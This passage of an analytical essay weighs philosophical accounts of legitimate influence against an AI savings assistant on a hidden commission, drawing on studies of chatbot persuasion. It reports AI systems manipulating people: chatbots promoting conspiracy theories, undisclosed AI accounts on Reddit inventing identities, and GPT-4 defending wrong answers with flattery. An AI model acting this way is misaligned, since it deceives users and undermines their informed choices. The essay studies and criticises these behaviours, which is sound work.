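Mara may never see the assistant turn down a commission, but she can observe her own reaction, and she noticed nothing to object to. Philosophers in one tradition treat the absence of objection as part of what makes a desire a person's own. Those in another suspect that whoever benefits from that absence may have produced it. The two groups still agree about which reactions count.

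### Desires a person would not fight

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that all our preferences have causes outside us. We still care whether they are our own, because being free to act on a desire seems worth much less if the desire isn't really ours.

Christman looks for the answer in the desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. For Mara's wish to move her savings, they amount to this:

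1. She did not resist the way her wish developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

These conditions are about how Mara came to want the account, not the account itself. Suppose the assistant described each rival account in one dull line because of the commission. Her wish for the account is her own if she wouldn't have minded this, but not if she would have objected, however calm she felt during the conversation.

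Warmth could inhibit self-reflection. If the assistant's kindness made the user feel rude for even wondering about its motives, her lack of resistance would not be evidence that its influence was legitimate. The experiments on tone did not show how often that happens.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman admits two remaining problems. What someone *would* have resisted can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as whether Mara had slept badly. People's judgment of a desire can also differ from their judgment of how they acquired it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates their crotchety teacher's methods.

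Mara could likewise resent the hidden commission and still want the 4% account. She now has good reasons for wanting it, so it would be odd to say that the wish is not her own. It would be more natural to treat her resentment as a complaint about the operator and her continuing wish as a point in favour of the account.

Mele also notes that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Mara might choose the account sensibly and then cling to it irrationally after the rate falls to 1%. Christman told Mele that he wanted the condition to require minimal rationality in the present too.

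### Complaints that never form

*Power* (Lukes, 2021), first published in 1974, offers a darker explanation of calm acceptance. Lukes says that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied power by looking at who won open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that powerful people can keep a dispute off the agenda. But Bachrach and Baratz thought that researchers who found no conflict, open or hidden, should presume that people agreed.

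Lukes thinks the most effective use of power is to stop conflict from arising. Powerful people can do this by shaping what others want, or by making an unfair arrangement seem natural. Researchers who treat the absence of grievances as genuine agreement miss this use of power, because they rule out manufactured agreement by definition.

His main example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana. They were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, US Steel. One activist there recalled that the company's executives would nod sympathetically, agree that pollution was terrible and do nothing. The activist thought a fight might have accomplished something.

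The company's executives in Gary gave their opponents nothing to argue against, which makes them an uncomfortable precedent for a chatbot that never argues. But the activists already had a grievance, so the executives' manner weakened a complaint rather than preventing one. Crenson attributes the wider silence in Gary mostly to the company's reputation for power.

Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, looks back on his 1980 book, which asked why glaring inequality in a poor mining region met with so little rebellion. He had concluded that the companies' control of land and minerals kept some issues and voices out of politics, and that in extreme cases power can lead people to accept and even defend an unjust situation.

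Gaventa also discusses James Scott's criticism that Gaventa might have overlooked resistance that people hid from researchers and elites. Lukes (2012) summarises Scott's view as saying that dominated people pretend to consent in public but voice their dissent in private.

Chatbot companies could make the same mistake if they rely on transcripts. Mara might thank the assistant, then tell her sister that it was obviously selling something. A company that counted objections in its chat logs would record her as satisfied.

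Lukes accepts that a researcher who claims hidden power must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify how the power worked. Open conflict makes the first task easy, because the losers have already said what they wanted. When nobody objects, the researcher needs a comparison, as Crenson had with East Chicago.

Randomised experiments provide much better evidence of influence. The Bayreuth experiment could show that the chatbot changed people's choices, whether or not they resisted it, because some participants chose without advice.

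Critics of Lukes's approach worry that it lets researchers see power wherever they like. Nelson Polsby objected to outsiders deciding which things that didn't happen should matter to a community. Raymond Wolfinger pointed out that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, the theory may be wrong. Lukes replies that power may be at work even where it is hard to demonstrate. That is true, but it is not a reason to believe that power is at work in any particular case.

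He also says that B, not A, should identify B's interests, choosing with some autonomy and independently of A's power. By this standard, the operator can't declare that the switch is good for Mara, and a critic should also be cautious about declaring that she has been exploited.

### Acceptance that power produced

Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that a legitimate state must be able to justify its power to each person it rules. Williams adds the "critical theory principle", under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. For example, if a government indoctrinates children in its schools, their later belief in its legitimacy doesn't help justify it.

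Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes a test from one of Williams's earlier books. Under this test, people who learn that they accept a moral claim *only* because somebody's power made them accept it have no reason to go on accepting it. Aytac thinks the underlying problem is circular reasoning, because the pupils trust their instructors on the instructors' own authority.

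The assistant doesn't coerce Mara, so the principle applies to her only by analogy. If she trusts its recommendation only because she asked whether she could and it said yes, her reasoning is circular. Reading the bank's terms would give her an independent reason to trust it, even if the assistant sent her the link.

Aytac objects that the principle can imply domination where there is none. Some people accept a government's claims because they identify with it, and they may identify with it because of how it treats *other* people. Their reasons are poor, but the government has not dominated them. Similarly, Mara might trust the assistant because it shares her grandmother's name. That would be a mistake, but the operator need not have wronged her.

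### Reactions after learning the facts

Christman writes about a person's desires, Lukes about people's interests and Williams about a state's authority. All three give little weight to whether someone resists at the time. They care about how that person would react if they understood how the influence worked and could think about it freely.

Mara's reaction during the conversation and her informed reaction can combine in four ways.

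| During the conversation | After learning how the assistant worked | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | No objection | The reasons were good, or she trusted it for good reason |
| No resistance | Objects | She lacked a fact that mattered to her |
| Resists | No objection | The tone annoyed her, but the advice was fair |
| Resists | Objects | Her suspicion was right, or she is sticking to her first reaction |

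The philosopher Annette Baier proposed a similar test for trust in her 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust". Roughly, a relationship of trust is morally sound if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. It fails the test if one side relies on concealment or on the other's fear.

If the operator relies on Mara wanting higher interest, it can safely tell her so, but if it relies on her never asking about the commission, telling her might end the relationship. Baier's test also works for warmth. An operator could comfortably tell customers that it made the assistant friendly because many people find money stressful, but it would be less willing to tell them that friendly assistants sell more accounts. The British experiment on disclosure was a rough test of this kind, and about half of the chatbot's influence remained when people knew its purpose.

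Passing the test does not prove that trust is well placed. Mara might learn about the commission, forgive it, and still believe that the 4% is permanent. She might also object for a bad reason, such as a general dislike of chatbots. If she has already lost money, she may resent the whole conversation, while a customer who gained may forgive too much. Asking both of them before they know how the account turned out would be fairer.

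### Lowering resistance on purpose

A lack of resistance often has an innocent explanation. Mara may have agreed already, found the reasons good or relied on a source that had earned her trust. People can also lack a grievance without anyone having talked them out of it. Lukes describes how people adjust their desires to what they think is feasible, which the philosopher Jon Elster called adaptive preferences. If Mara has always believed that small savers can't get more than 2%, she will feel no resentment towards her old bank.

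Some professionals deliberately lower resistance and think this is the respectful thing to do. In motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people with problems such as heavy drinking, a counsellor asks questions and reflects the answers back instead of arguing for change, so that clients put their own reasons for changing into words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) explains that part of the method's purpose is to avoid provoking people into defending what they already think.

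Defenders of motivational interviewing can say that the reasons and the decision both belong to the client. The obvious criticism is that the counsellor chooses which remarks to follow up, and so steers clients who may think they are steering themselves. Miller and Rollnick take this seriously and warn counsellors not to use the method to steer someone towards an outcome in which the counsellor has a personal stake, which would rule out an assistant working on commission. The method seems to pass Baier's test when a client wants to drink less, because the counsellor can explain the technique to the client and it would still work.

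A 2010 meta-analysis by Brad Lundahl's team, covering 119 studies, found that the method had a modest average benefit of 0.28 standard deviations over weak comparisons such as waiting lists. It was not reliably better than other specific treatments.

An AI version did worse. In two experiments in May 2024, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on the teaching of controversial topics in schools (1,819 people). It used one of four approaches:

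- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview

The researchers had predicted that the interview would work best, but it was often the weakest. It had no reliable effect on attitudes toward immigration, while the other approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points in the two experiments.

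During the interviews, the model offered no new information and worked with whatever people brought up. If resistance were the main protection for people's opinions, a method designed to avoid it should have done better than it did. But the conversations were short, and these people had not come for help with a problem, as a counsellor's clients usually have, so the interviews may not have lowered their resistance much.

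Research on non-judgemental canvassing also supports the idea that resistance matters. Canvassers ask voters about their experiences, listen without criticising and share stories of their own. In 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect on hostility towards unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that added a non-judgemental exchange of stories but were otherwise the same reduced hostility for at least four months.

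The effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations. A randomly chosen voter who had the full conversation would be less hostile than a randomly chosen voter who had not about 52% of the time.

A critic could complain that the canvasser's sympathy is a tool, and that voters may mistake a planned exercise for a chat. The best defence is that canvassers can say whom they represent, tell true stories and leave when asked. A chatbot could easily say whom it represents and stop when asked, but it has no life story to tell, and making one up would deceive people.

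### How much silence reveals

Honest people also lower resistance, so its absence can't prove anything bad. It could still be evidence, and the following invented figures illustrate how strong that evidence might be.

Suppose that 10% of conversations like Mara's involve illegitimate influence, and that people show no resistance in 90% of those. How much we can infer from a lack of resistance then depends on how often people show none to *legitimate* influence. The table compares two possibilities for 1,000 conversations.

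| | 80% of legitimate cases meet no resistance | 30% of legitimate cases meet no resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate cases without resistance | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate cases without resistance | 720 | 270 |
| Chance that a case without resistance is illegitimate | 90 in 810, or 11% | 90 in 360, or 25% |

A lack of resistance is weak evidence of illegitimate influence unless we had reason to expect resistance. Seeing none raises a 10% probability of illegitimate influence to only 11% if people rarely resist legitimate influence, but to 25% if they usually resist it.

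For example, suppose Mara normally argues with her brother for an hour before changing her phone contract. If she moves all her savings after two minutes with the assistant, that is surprising, and her brother might reasonably ask what happened. It would not be surprising if she had already wanted to move them for months.

A lack of resistance can even be evidence that influence is legitimate. Suppose 10% of attempts at influence are illegitimate, and that illegitimate persuaders are often pushy, so only 50% of their attempts meet no resistance, compared with 80% of legitimate ones. Seeing no resistance would then lower the probability that an attempt is illegitimate from 10% to about 6%.

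Actual chatbots may be closer to the 11% case. In the British experiment, about 93% of people did not openly disagree with a chatbot that hid its purpose, compared with about 85% when they knew its purpose. If we crudely treat the hidden purpose as illegitimate and the disclosed one as legitimate, a lack of open disagreement would raise a 10% suspicion of illegitimate influence to just under 11%.

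These calculations are a problem for the argument about missing resistance. Premise 2 is that warm AI delivery keeps resistance from arising. If so, it presumably does this for honest assistants as well as dishonest ones, and nearly everyone will be calm in both cases. The more strongly premise 2 holds, the less anyone can learn from a lack of resistance. To avoid this problem, a defender would have to show that warmth suppresses resistance mainly when the influence is illegitimate, and none of the experiments on tone has shown that.

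Facts about incentives can be much more informative. If half of all assistants working on an undisclosed commission mislead their customers, learning that Mara's assistant works on one would raise the probability that it is misleading her from 10% to 50%. With the same rates of silence as in the 11% case, her lack of resistance would then add only three percentage points.

### The more collaborative chatbot

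The experiments by Costello and colleagues allow a test with real data, because the researchers knew which chatbot was trying to mislead people. In the first experiment, 1,092 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

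People rated the chatbot from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). The one promoting the theory scored 0.83 and the one debunking it scored 0.41, though people thought the two were about equally biased. The researchers gave both chatbots matching instructions, except for which side to argue. They suggest that the promoter seemed more collaborative because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so it affirmed their judgement while the debunker challenged it.

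A collaborative feel was therefore only a weak warning sign in this experiment. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, someone using them to guess which chatbot a person had met would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even 58% may be too high, because a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, gave the *debunker* better overall ratings, which conflicts with the results of the first two experiments.

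Learning the facts had a much larger effect. The researchers told people who had talked to the promoter that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted the promoter's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one person's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%.

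Belief ended up below its starting point, so the second chatbot must have persuaded people as well as cancelled the first one's influence. The fourth experiment helps a little with this problem, because people who had talked to the debunker also had a corrective conversation, and the debunker's influence persisted. So corrections separated the two kinds of influence far better than ratings did. But the correcting chatbot was meant to rebut false claims, which gave it the same aim as the debunker. A cleaner test would show people the first chatbot's instructions and let them reconsider without another chatbot arguing with them.

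Such a test would need to reveal missing context as well as false statements. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theories by about 4.6 points, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Someone who learned only that most of its claims were accurate might see no reason to object.

### Objections that had to wait

People can learn about an influence long after it has worked, as happened with the undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used the accounts to argue with members of the forum r/ChangeMyView. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, the accounts posted 1,532 comments. Some drew on guesses about a user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics.

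About 93% of the accounts' comments contained some disagreement or correction, although 73% also conceded something or agreed in part. Members of this forum expect others to challenge their opinions, and they could argue back freely. But they didn't know they were arguing with a machine, so they had no chance to object to that.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after it had ended. Users and moderators then objected to the secret automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions morally and legally wrong, and all the accounts were banned.

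These objections fit Christman's point that people can later reject the way someone influenced them. They don't show that the arguments were bad. Like the piano player with the crotchety teacher, a user might condemn the experiment but keep a view that one of the accounts had persuaded them to adopt. The people who protested may not have been the people whose minds had changed.

But some users had a reason to reconsider their opinions too. About 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma. A user who learns that the supposed trauma counsellor was a language model can no longer treat the claimed experience as evidence.

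During those four months, the moderators could learn almost nothing from the lack of complaints about bots. Members who didn't suspect a bot would have stayed silent whether they were talking to one or to a person. In the calculation above, silence was nearly certain in both cases, so it could hardly change the probability of either.

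## Whether legitimate influence must be noticeable and resistible

Members of the Reddit forum could answer every argument the hidden accounts made, but they had little chance of noticing that a machine was writing the arguments. People can have the ability to resist influence without the ability to notice it, or the reverse. Premise 4 treats the two as one ability when it holds that influence is illegitimate if its target could not notice and resist it.

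The premise could rest on any of three conditions:

- The target does notice the influence.
- The target would notice it if they were watchful.
- The target could block it if they wanted to.

A condition is necessary if no influence is legitimate without it, and sufficient if any influence that meets it is legitimate. Four episodes from Mara's life can serve as test cases.

- **The sum.** A friend shows Mara that an account paying 4% for three months and 1% for nine earns (3 × 4 + 9 × 1) ÷ 12 = 1.75% over the year. She follows each step and can't help believing the result.
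- **The guilt trip.** Her brother works for her old bank and keeps telling her how hurt he will be if she leaves. She sees exactly what he is doing, and she stays.
- **The teacher.** When Mara was ten and had no feelings about arithmetic either way, a teacher praised her attempts and called on her when she looked sure of the answer. She grew to like the subject and never noticed why.
- **The commission.** The assistant recommends the sound 4% account, and the operator hides the fact that it earns money if she switches.

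Most people would accept the sum and the teacher, object at least mildly to the guilt trip, and have doubts about the commission.

### What a watchful person could see

Actually noticing an influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be legitimate. The teacher's encouragement was legitimate even though Mara didn't notice it, and noticing her brother's guilt trip doesn't make it respectful. Requiring people to notice an influence would also make its legitimacy depend on whether they happen to be paying attention.

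A more plausible requirement is that people be *able* to notice the influence. Philosophers have developed this requirement mainly for nudges, which make people more likely to choose an option by changing how the options are presented, without removing any. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, compares the cafeteria with an imaginary campaign that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Suppose the pictures worked and the government announced that it was using them. Viewers would know about the practice but still couldn't spot any particular picture. A diner, by contrast, can see how someone has arranged the shelf. Bovens therefore requires that a watchful person could in principle unmask each use of a technique. The cafeteria needn't put up a sign, which might weaken the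 nudge, but people who never agreed to nudging must be able to notice it and raise the alarm if the government goes too far.

Influence that is noticeable "in principle" could still take a lot of investigation to detect. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, limits the phrase to what someone could find out with reasonable effort and understanding. People should be able to learn about the general technique and then infer when somebody is using it on them. Schmidt points out that this is no more than we expect of other policies. For example, few car buyers know which safety rules shaped their car, but they could look them up.

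*Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) separates three kinds of fact that someone might notice about a nudge: facts about the arrangement itself, about its effect on people, and about the person who arranged it for that effect. If the assistant describes each rival account in one dull line, Mara can see that the lines are dull, and she may also know that dull descriptions put people off. But she can't tell from reading them that the operator wanted them dull because of a commission.

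Mara is also in a worse position than the diner because everybody in the cafeteria sees the same shelf, while an assistant can write a new description for every customer. Unless she asks elsewhere, she has nothing to compare hers with, so her ability to notice the commission depends on what the operator publishes. A line disclosing it next to the recommendation would meet Schmidt's standard, but a clause on page 14 of the terms probably wouldn't, at least for a decision worth a couple of hundred dollars a year.

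The guilt trip shows that being able to notice isn't enough either. Bovens later gave another example in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?* Suppose the government published a list of which subliminal images it had put in which programmes. Viewers could look up every one, yet they would still be upset if the images led them to become organ donors or have smaller families. Bovens suspects that the problem is how the change comes about, since viewers have no part in what the images do to them, whereas diners develop a taste for healthy food partly through their own choices.

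It is less clear whether influence must be noticeable to be legitimate. If the teacher had waited half a second longer for Mara's answers than for other children's, no ten-year-old would have noticed. That seems harmless, perhaps because the teacher could have explained it to Mara's parents without embarrassment. If a watchful person's ability to notice influence matters mainly as a check on abuse, other checks might work too.

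### Saghai's conditions for easy resistance

Someone can notice an influence and be unable to do anything about it. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, addresses this by asking how much control an influence has over its target. An influence is "substantially noncontrolling" when the target could easily not do what the influencer wants if she did not want to do it. To check this, Saghai asks whether the target could effortlessly oppose the pressure. She can if she meets three conditions:

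1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the inclination that the pressure triggers in her.
3. No influence or circumstance significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of those two capacities.

The last condition matters most in practice. Saghai lists the typical things that undermine people's capacities: time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, having too much to think about and submission to a perceived authority. For policies aimed at many people, the standard is what an average person in the group could manage. Saghai's example of a failure is a television advertisement that viewers could resist, but not easily, because a voice reads out the drug's side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

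On this account, the guilt trip is controlling even though Mara recognizes it, because it would take her some effort to override the guilt her brother has stirred up. That seems right, and a test based only on whether she notices the pressure couldn't explain it.

The hidden commission is harder to classify. Mara could close the window at any moment, so in one sense she could easily resist the advice. But Saghai holds that an influence isn't easily resistible if the influencer weakens people's capacities by deceiving them or concealing material information. People lower their guard when they expect an authority to tell the truth. It is debatable whether the commission is material, because it affects how much Mara should trust the advice but not what the account pays.

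Bovens objects that deception is a different problem. Viewers can easily see that a drug advertisement is meant to influence them, but they may miss the content of the warning. Likewise, Mara can easily tell that the assistant is recommending an account, but not that the 4% is temporary. The objection works against the condition about awareness, but Saghai can answer it with the other two conditions, because a false belief about the rate leaves Mara with no reason to hold back. The drawback is that "resistible" then becomes quite broad, since it includes having the facts one would need in order to want to resist.

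Saghai's definition doesn't cover the teacher's encouragement. It depends on what would happen if the target did not want to do something, and it doesn't apply when she has no preference and none follows from her other wants. At ten, Mara had no view of arithmetic for the encouragement to overcome. But she already wants more interest on her money, so a bad recommendation of a new bank account could conflict with that want even if she has never heard of the account. The definition would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that shapes tastes people don't yet have.

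Saghai accepts that influence may be permissible even when it isn't easily resistible. For example, coercing someone may be justified if it stops them from harming others. This doesn't refute premise 4, since other considerations can outweigh a real fault. Saghai also notes that an easily resistible influence can still be wrong because the influencer has no business exerting it. For example, Mara can easily ignore a stranger who politely brings up her pension on the bus every morning, but he still shouldn't do it.

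| Case | Mara notices | She could notice if watchful | She could easily block it | At first sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | Yes | Yes | No | Fine |
| The guilt trip | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Wrong |
| The teacher | No | Probably | Doesn't apply | Fine |
| The commission | No | Only if the operator publishes it | She can refuse the account, but lacks a reason to doubt the advice | Doubtful |

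The sum and the guilt trip get almost the same answers and opposite verdicts. Something other than noticing and blocking must explain the difference.

### Unable to resist a good reason

Mara can't reject the sum even if she wants to. She might have been looking forward to the new account and wish it came to more than 1.75%. Taken literally, premise 4 would make her friend's arithmetic illegitimate, which is absurd.

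Saghai avoids this result by treating rational persuasion separately. A person who weighs reasons and accepts them is not under anyone's control, however compelling the reasons are. When we call an argument irresistible, we are describing how good it is, not claiming that the speaker has exerted pressure nobody could withstand.

Mara can't resist either the calculation or her brother's guilt trip. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine changing the reasons and keeping everything else the same. If the account paid 4% for eleven months and 1% for one, the same method would give 3.75%, and Mara would believe that instead, because her belief follows the facts. The guilt trip would work just as well if the old bank paid no interest at all, so its effect on her doesn't depend on whether her brother is right.

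This suggests a better version of premise 4. Influence is illegitimate if the target could not easily have avoided going along with it *even if the reasons had been bad*. Under this version, the guilt trip counts as illegitimate but the sum does not. It also fits the test of sound and unsound advice proposed earlier, which measures how much people's agreement depends on the reasons. The Bayreuth chatbot's success in promoting the worse fund is a bad sign by this standard. However, it shows only that participants did not resist the bad case, and many of them might have been able to resist it.

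The amended premise has two weak points. People differ in which bad reasons they can detect. Saghai notes that mathematicians resist misleading statistics more easily than other people do. In the same way, an accountant could resist a fallacious sum that Mara couldn't. Mara also couldn't tell from her own experience whether the sum was fallacious or valid.

Bovens offers a harder case, in which parents who used to hit their children in anger say, after a campaign against child abuse, that they could no longer do it even if they wanted to. The campaign may have worked through shocking pictures that would have been just as effective for a worse cause. Bovens sees nothing disrespectful in it, and most people would probably agree. Perhaps we excuse the campaign because its goal is so plainly good. If so, some influence that ignores the quality of reasons is acceptable, and the amended premise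 is a strong presumption with exceptions rather than a strict rule.

### Resisting without noticing

Premise 4 also assumes that people must notice an influence before they can resist it. De Marco and Douglas argue that this is false. In their example, a company's chief executive has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level and tells no one. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks past the snacks and picks something healthy. He resists the influence easily, even though he has no idea that anyone arranged the shelf or that the arrangement might affect him.

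A critic could reply that Jacob felt no temptation and so had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas then introduce Liliana, who does feel tempted, reminds herself why she is on a diet and walks on. In another version she imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud and stops wanting it, still without knowing about the chief executive's plan.

The critic could also say that Liliana resisted a craving and not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. But resistibility would then matter much less morally. If a nudge barely affected someone, and she did what she would have done anyway for her own reasons, it would still count as one she couldn't resist because she couldn't have discovered it. De Marco and Douglas think it makes more sense to say that anyone who deliberately acts against what a nudge is meant to achieve has resisted it.

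So a habit can protect Mara from steering she can't detect. If she never moves money on the day someone suggests it, and always looks up the rate over a full year on the bank's own page, she will turn down the three-month offer without suspecting a commission. The habit protects her less well against omissions, because she can follow it and still end up with a decent account, never having heard of a better one.

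Telling people about an influence can make it harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas describe an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default and openly explains why. Employees may take the explanation as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. De Marco and Douglas also note that the limited research on nudges has often found that transparency has no effect on how well they work. But disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its influence in the British policy experiment, so the effect of disclosure probably depends a lot on what people learn from it.

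### Who controls the influencer

Even if the operator discloses its commission, recommends only good accounts and makes them easy to refuse, it could still change the assistant's instructions later. Schmidt is mainly concerned with this kind of power, which he calls alien control. One party has alien control over another if it can influence the other's life in ways the other does not control. Schmidt draws on the republican view of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which holds that such power makes people less free even if nobody uses it.

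Control in this sense requires more than consent. In an example from Pettit, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives a partner the key to the candy cabinet but can get it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes on terms that the other person sets and can change. If that person could never get the key back, their original consent would not give them much control. Mara's click on "I accept" is closer to giving the key away for good, because she has no say in what the operator does afterwards.

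She needn't supervise every conversation herself. A rider who lets the horse go where it likes is still in control if pulling the reins would turn it. Schmidt argues that citizens can control government nudges in a similar way, through elections, courts, a free press and organisations that watch particular areas of policy. Private companies usually neither explain their marketing nor answer to the people it targets, so Schmidt supports public rules and counter-nudges to contain them.

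This adds something that noticing and resisting leave out, but it assesses the arrangement behind a conversation rather than the conversation itself. A customer could get excellent advice from an operator nobody controls, and it would be odd to say that the advice itself wronged her. Schmidt's condition also seems too demanding for ordinary trade if it means that every persuasive shopkeeper needs democratic oversight. It becomes more convincing as the influence reaches more people. Mara can walk out of a shop. If one company's assistant advised half the country on money, health and schools, it would be harder for her to leave, and a quiet change in the assistant's instructions would affect millions of people at once.

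### What a better-informed person would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, sets aside both noticing and resisting and looks at where influence leaves people. The comparison is with what they would think under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning that they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to consider it. The definitions are roughly these:

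- A statement is **deceptive** about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is **manipulative** about a choice if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse under those conditions.

On a yes-or-no question, influence deceives someone if it moves their confidence further from what it would be if they were fully informed. Say Mara is 60% confident that the new account is better, and would be 75% confident after reading everything about it, so she starts 15 points away. An assistant that raises her confidence to 80% leaves her 5 points away. One that raises it to 95% leaves her 20 points away, so it has deceived her even though it pushed her in the right direction.

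Tarsney chose these definitions with AI in mind. They don't require anyone to settle whether a language model has intentions, they cover true statements that mislead, and they rely on what the person herself would endorse, so nobody else has to decide what is good for her. The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because Tarsney wants researchers to be able to approximate them with real people, who may still reason badly. Tarsney doesn't think manipulation has to be covert, since people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still be harmed by it.

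Like Christman's and Baier's tests, this one concerns an informed reaction, but to the belief or choice itself rather than to how it came about. So influence that is easy to resist can fail the test, and influence that is hard to resist can pass it. Suppose the assistant mistakenly gives an outdated rate next to a link to the correct one. Mara could easily check, but if most customers don't, the statement tends to mislead them and Tarsney would call it deceptive. Now suppose the assistant wears her down over three hours until, at midnight, she agrees to a sound account that she would endorse when rested. She is too tired to resist easily, but the influence isn't manipulative on Tarsney's definition.

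The theories also disagree about the hidden commission. If the new account is better, Mara would endorse moving her money, so the recommendation isn't manipulative about that choice. It could still be deceptive if the assistant's impartial tone makes her more confident in the false belief that nobody is earning anything from her decision.

Tarsney accepts that this approach puts outcomes before process. An adviser so reliable that people follow it without thinking might be said to bypass their reasoning, but Tarsney doesn't think that is what should worry us. The approach is reasonable for a regulator comparing systems, since a regulator can measure customers' outcomes. It is less satisfying as an explanation of what Mara is owed, because she could reasonably resent the midnight session even though she likes the account.

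Measuring what people end up believing also takes a lot of work. Evaluators would have to record people's views before they talk to the system, afterwards, and again once they have studied the subject at length. Tarsney estimates that testing one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, so testing every customised version is unrealistic. He proposes alternatives, including separate AI systems that add missing context to what a chatbot tells people, and rules requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and the prompt that produced it. Under such rules, Mara could read the operator's instruction to promote one bank, and so notice an influence she otherwise couldn't. In practice, then, Tarsney's remedy has much in common with Bovens's requirement.

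### When the user pushes back

These conditions all treat resistance as something that reduces an influence, but a chatbot can respond to resistance. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in the replies.

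GPT-4 defended its answers when consultants tried to check them, and it argued harder as they continued to challenge it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their partnership.

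In this study, apology and flattery appeared after people had started to resist, so the friendliness was partly a response to resistance and didn't prevent it.

The study is weaker evidence about what consultants could withstand. Nobody randomly assigned them to push harder, and those who did may have received worse answers or asked harder questions. A good adviser would also give more reasons when challenged. The fault is defending a wrong answer, and Walsh reports that GPT-4 did this but gives no figures for how often it happened or how many consultants gave in. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants, and the discrepancy may reflect how many tried to check the answers.

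Stephen Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. A larger trial at the same firm gives some reason to doubt the second objection. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on a similar brand case, which the researchers marked as right or wrong, 84.5% of consultants working without AI answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The age of the model is a more serious limitation, because later systems may concede more readily. An assistant that conceded too readily would be no better, since Mara could then talk it out of good advice.

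Even so, the study points to a gap in Saghai's conditions. A consultant could ignore GPT-4 and write a different recommendation, so the influence was resistible. But if GPT-4 answers each objection with another page of figures to check, resisting gets more tiring as it goes on, and the attempt to resist makes the influence less *easily* resistible. A test applied only to the opening message would miss this. The researchers advise people to check answers outside the chat, where they don't have to argue with the assistant. If Mara doubts the rate, she will do better to open the bank's website than to object a fourth time.

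### Where the rules draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules without waiting for philosophers to agree. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the ban, and the text adopted in 2024 is close to it. A system falls under the ban only if all of the following are true:

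- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

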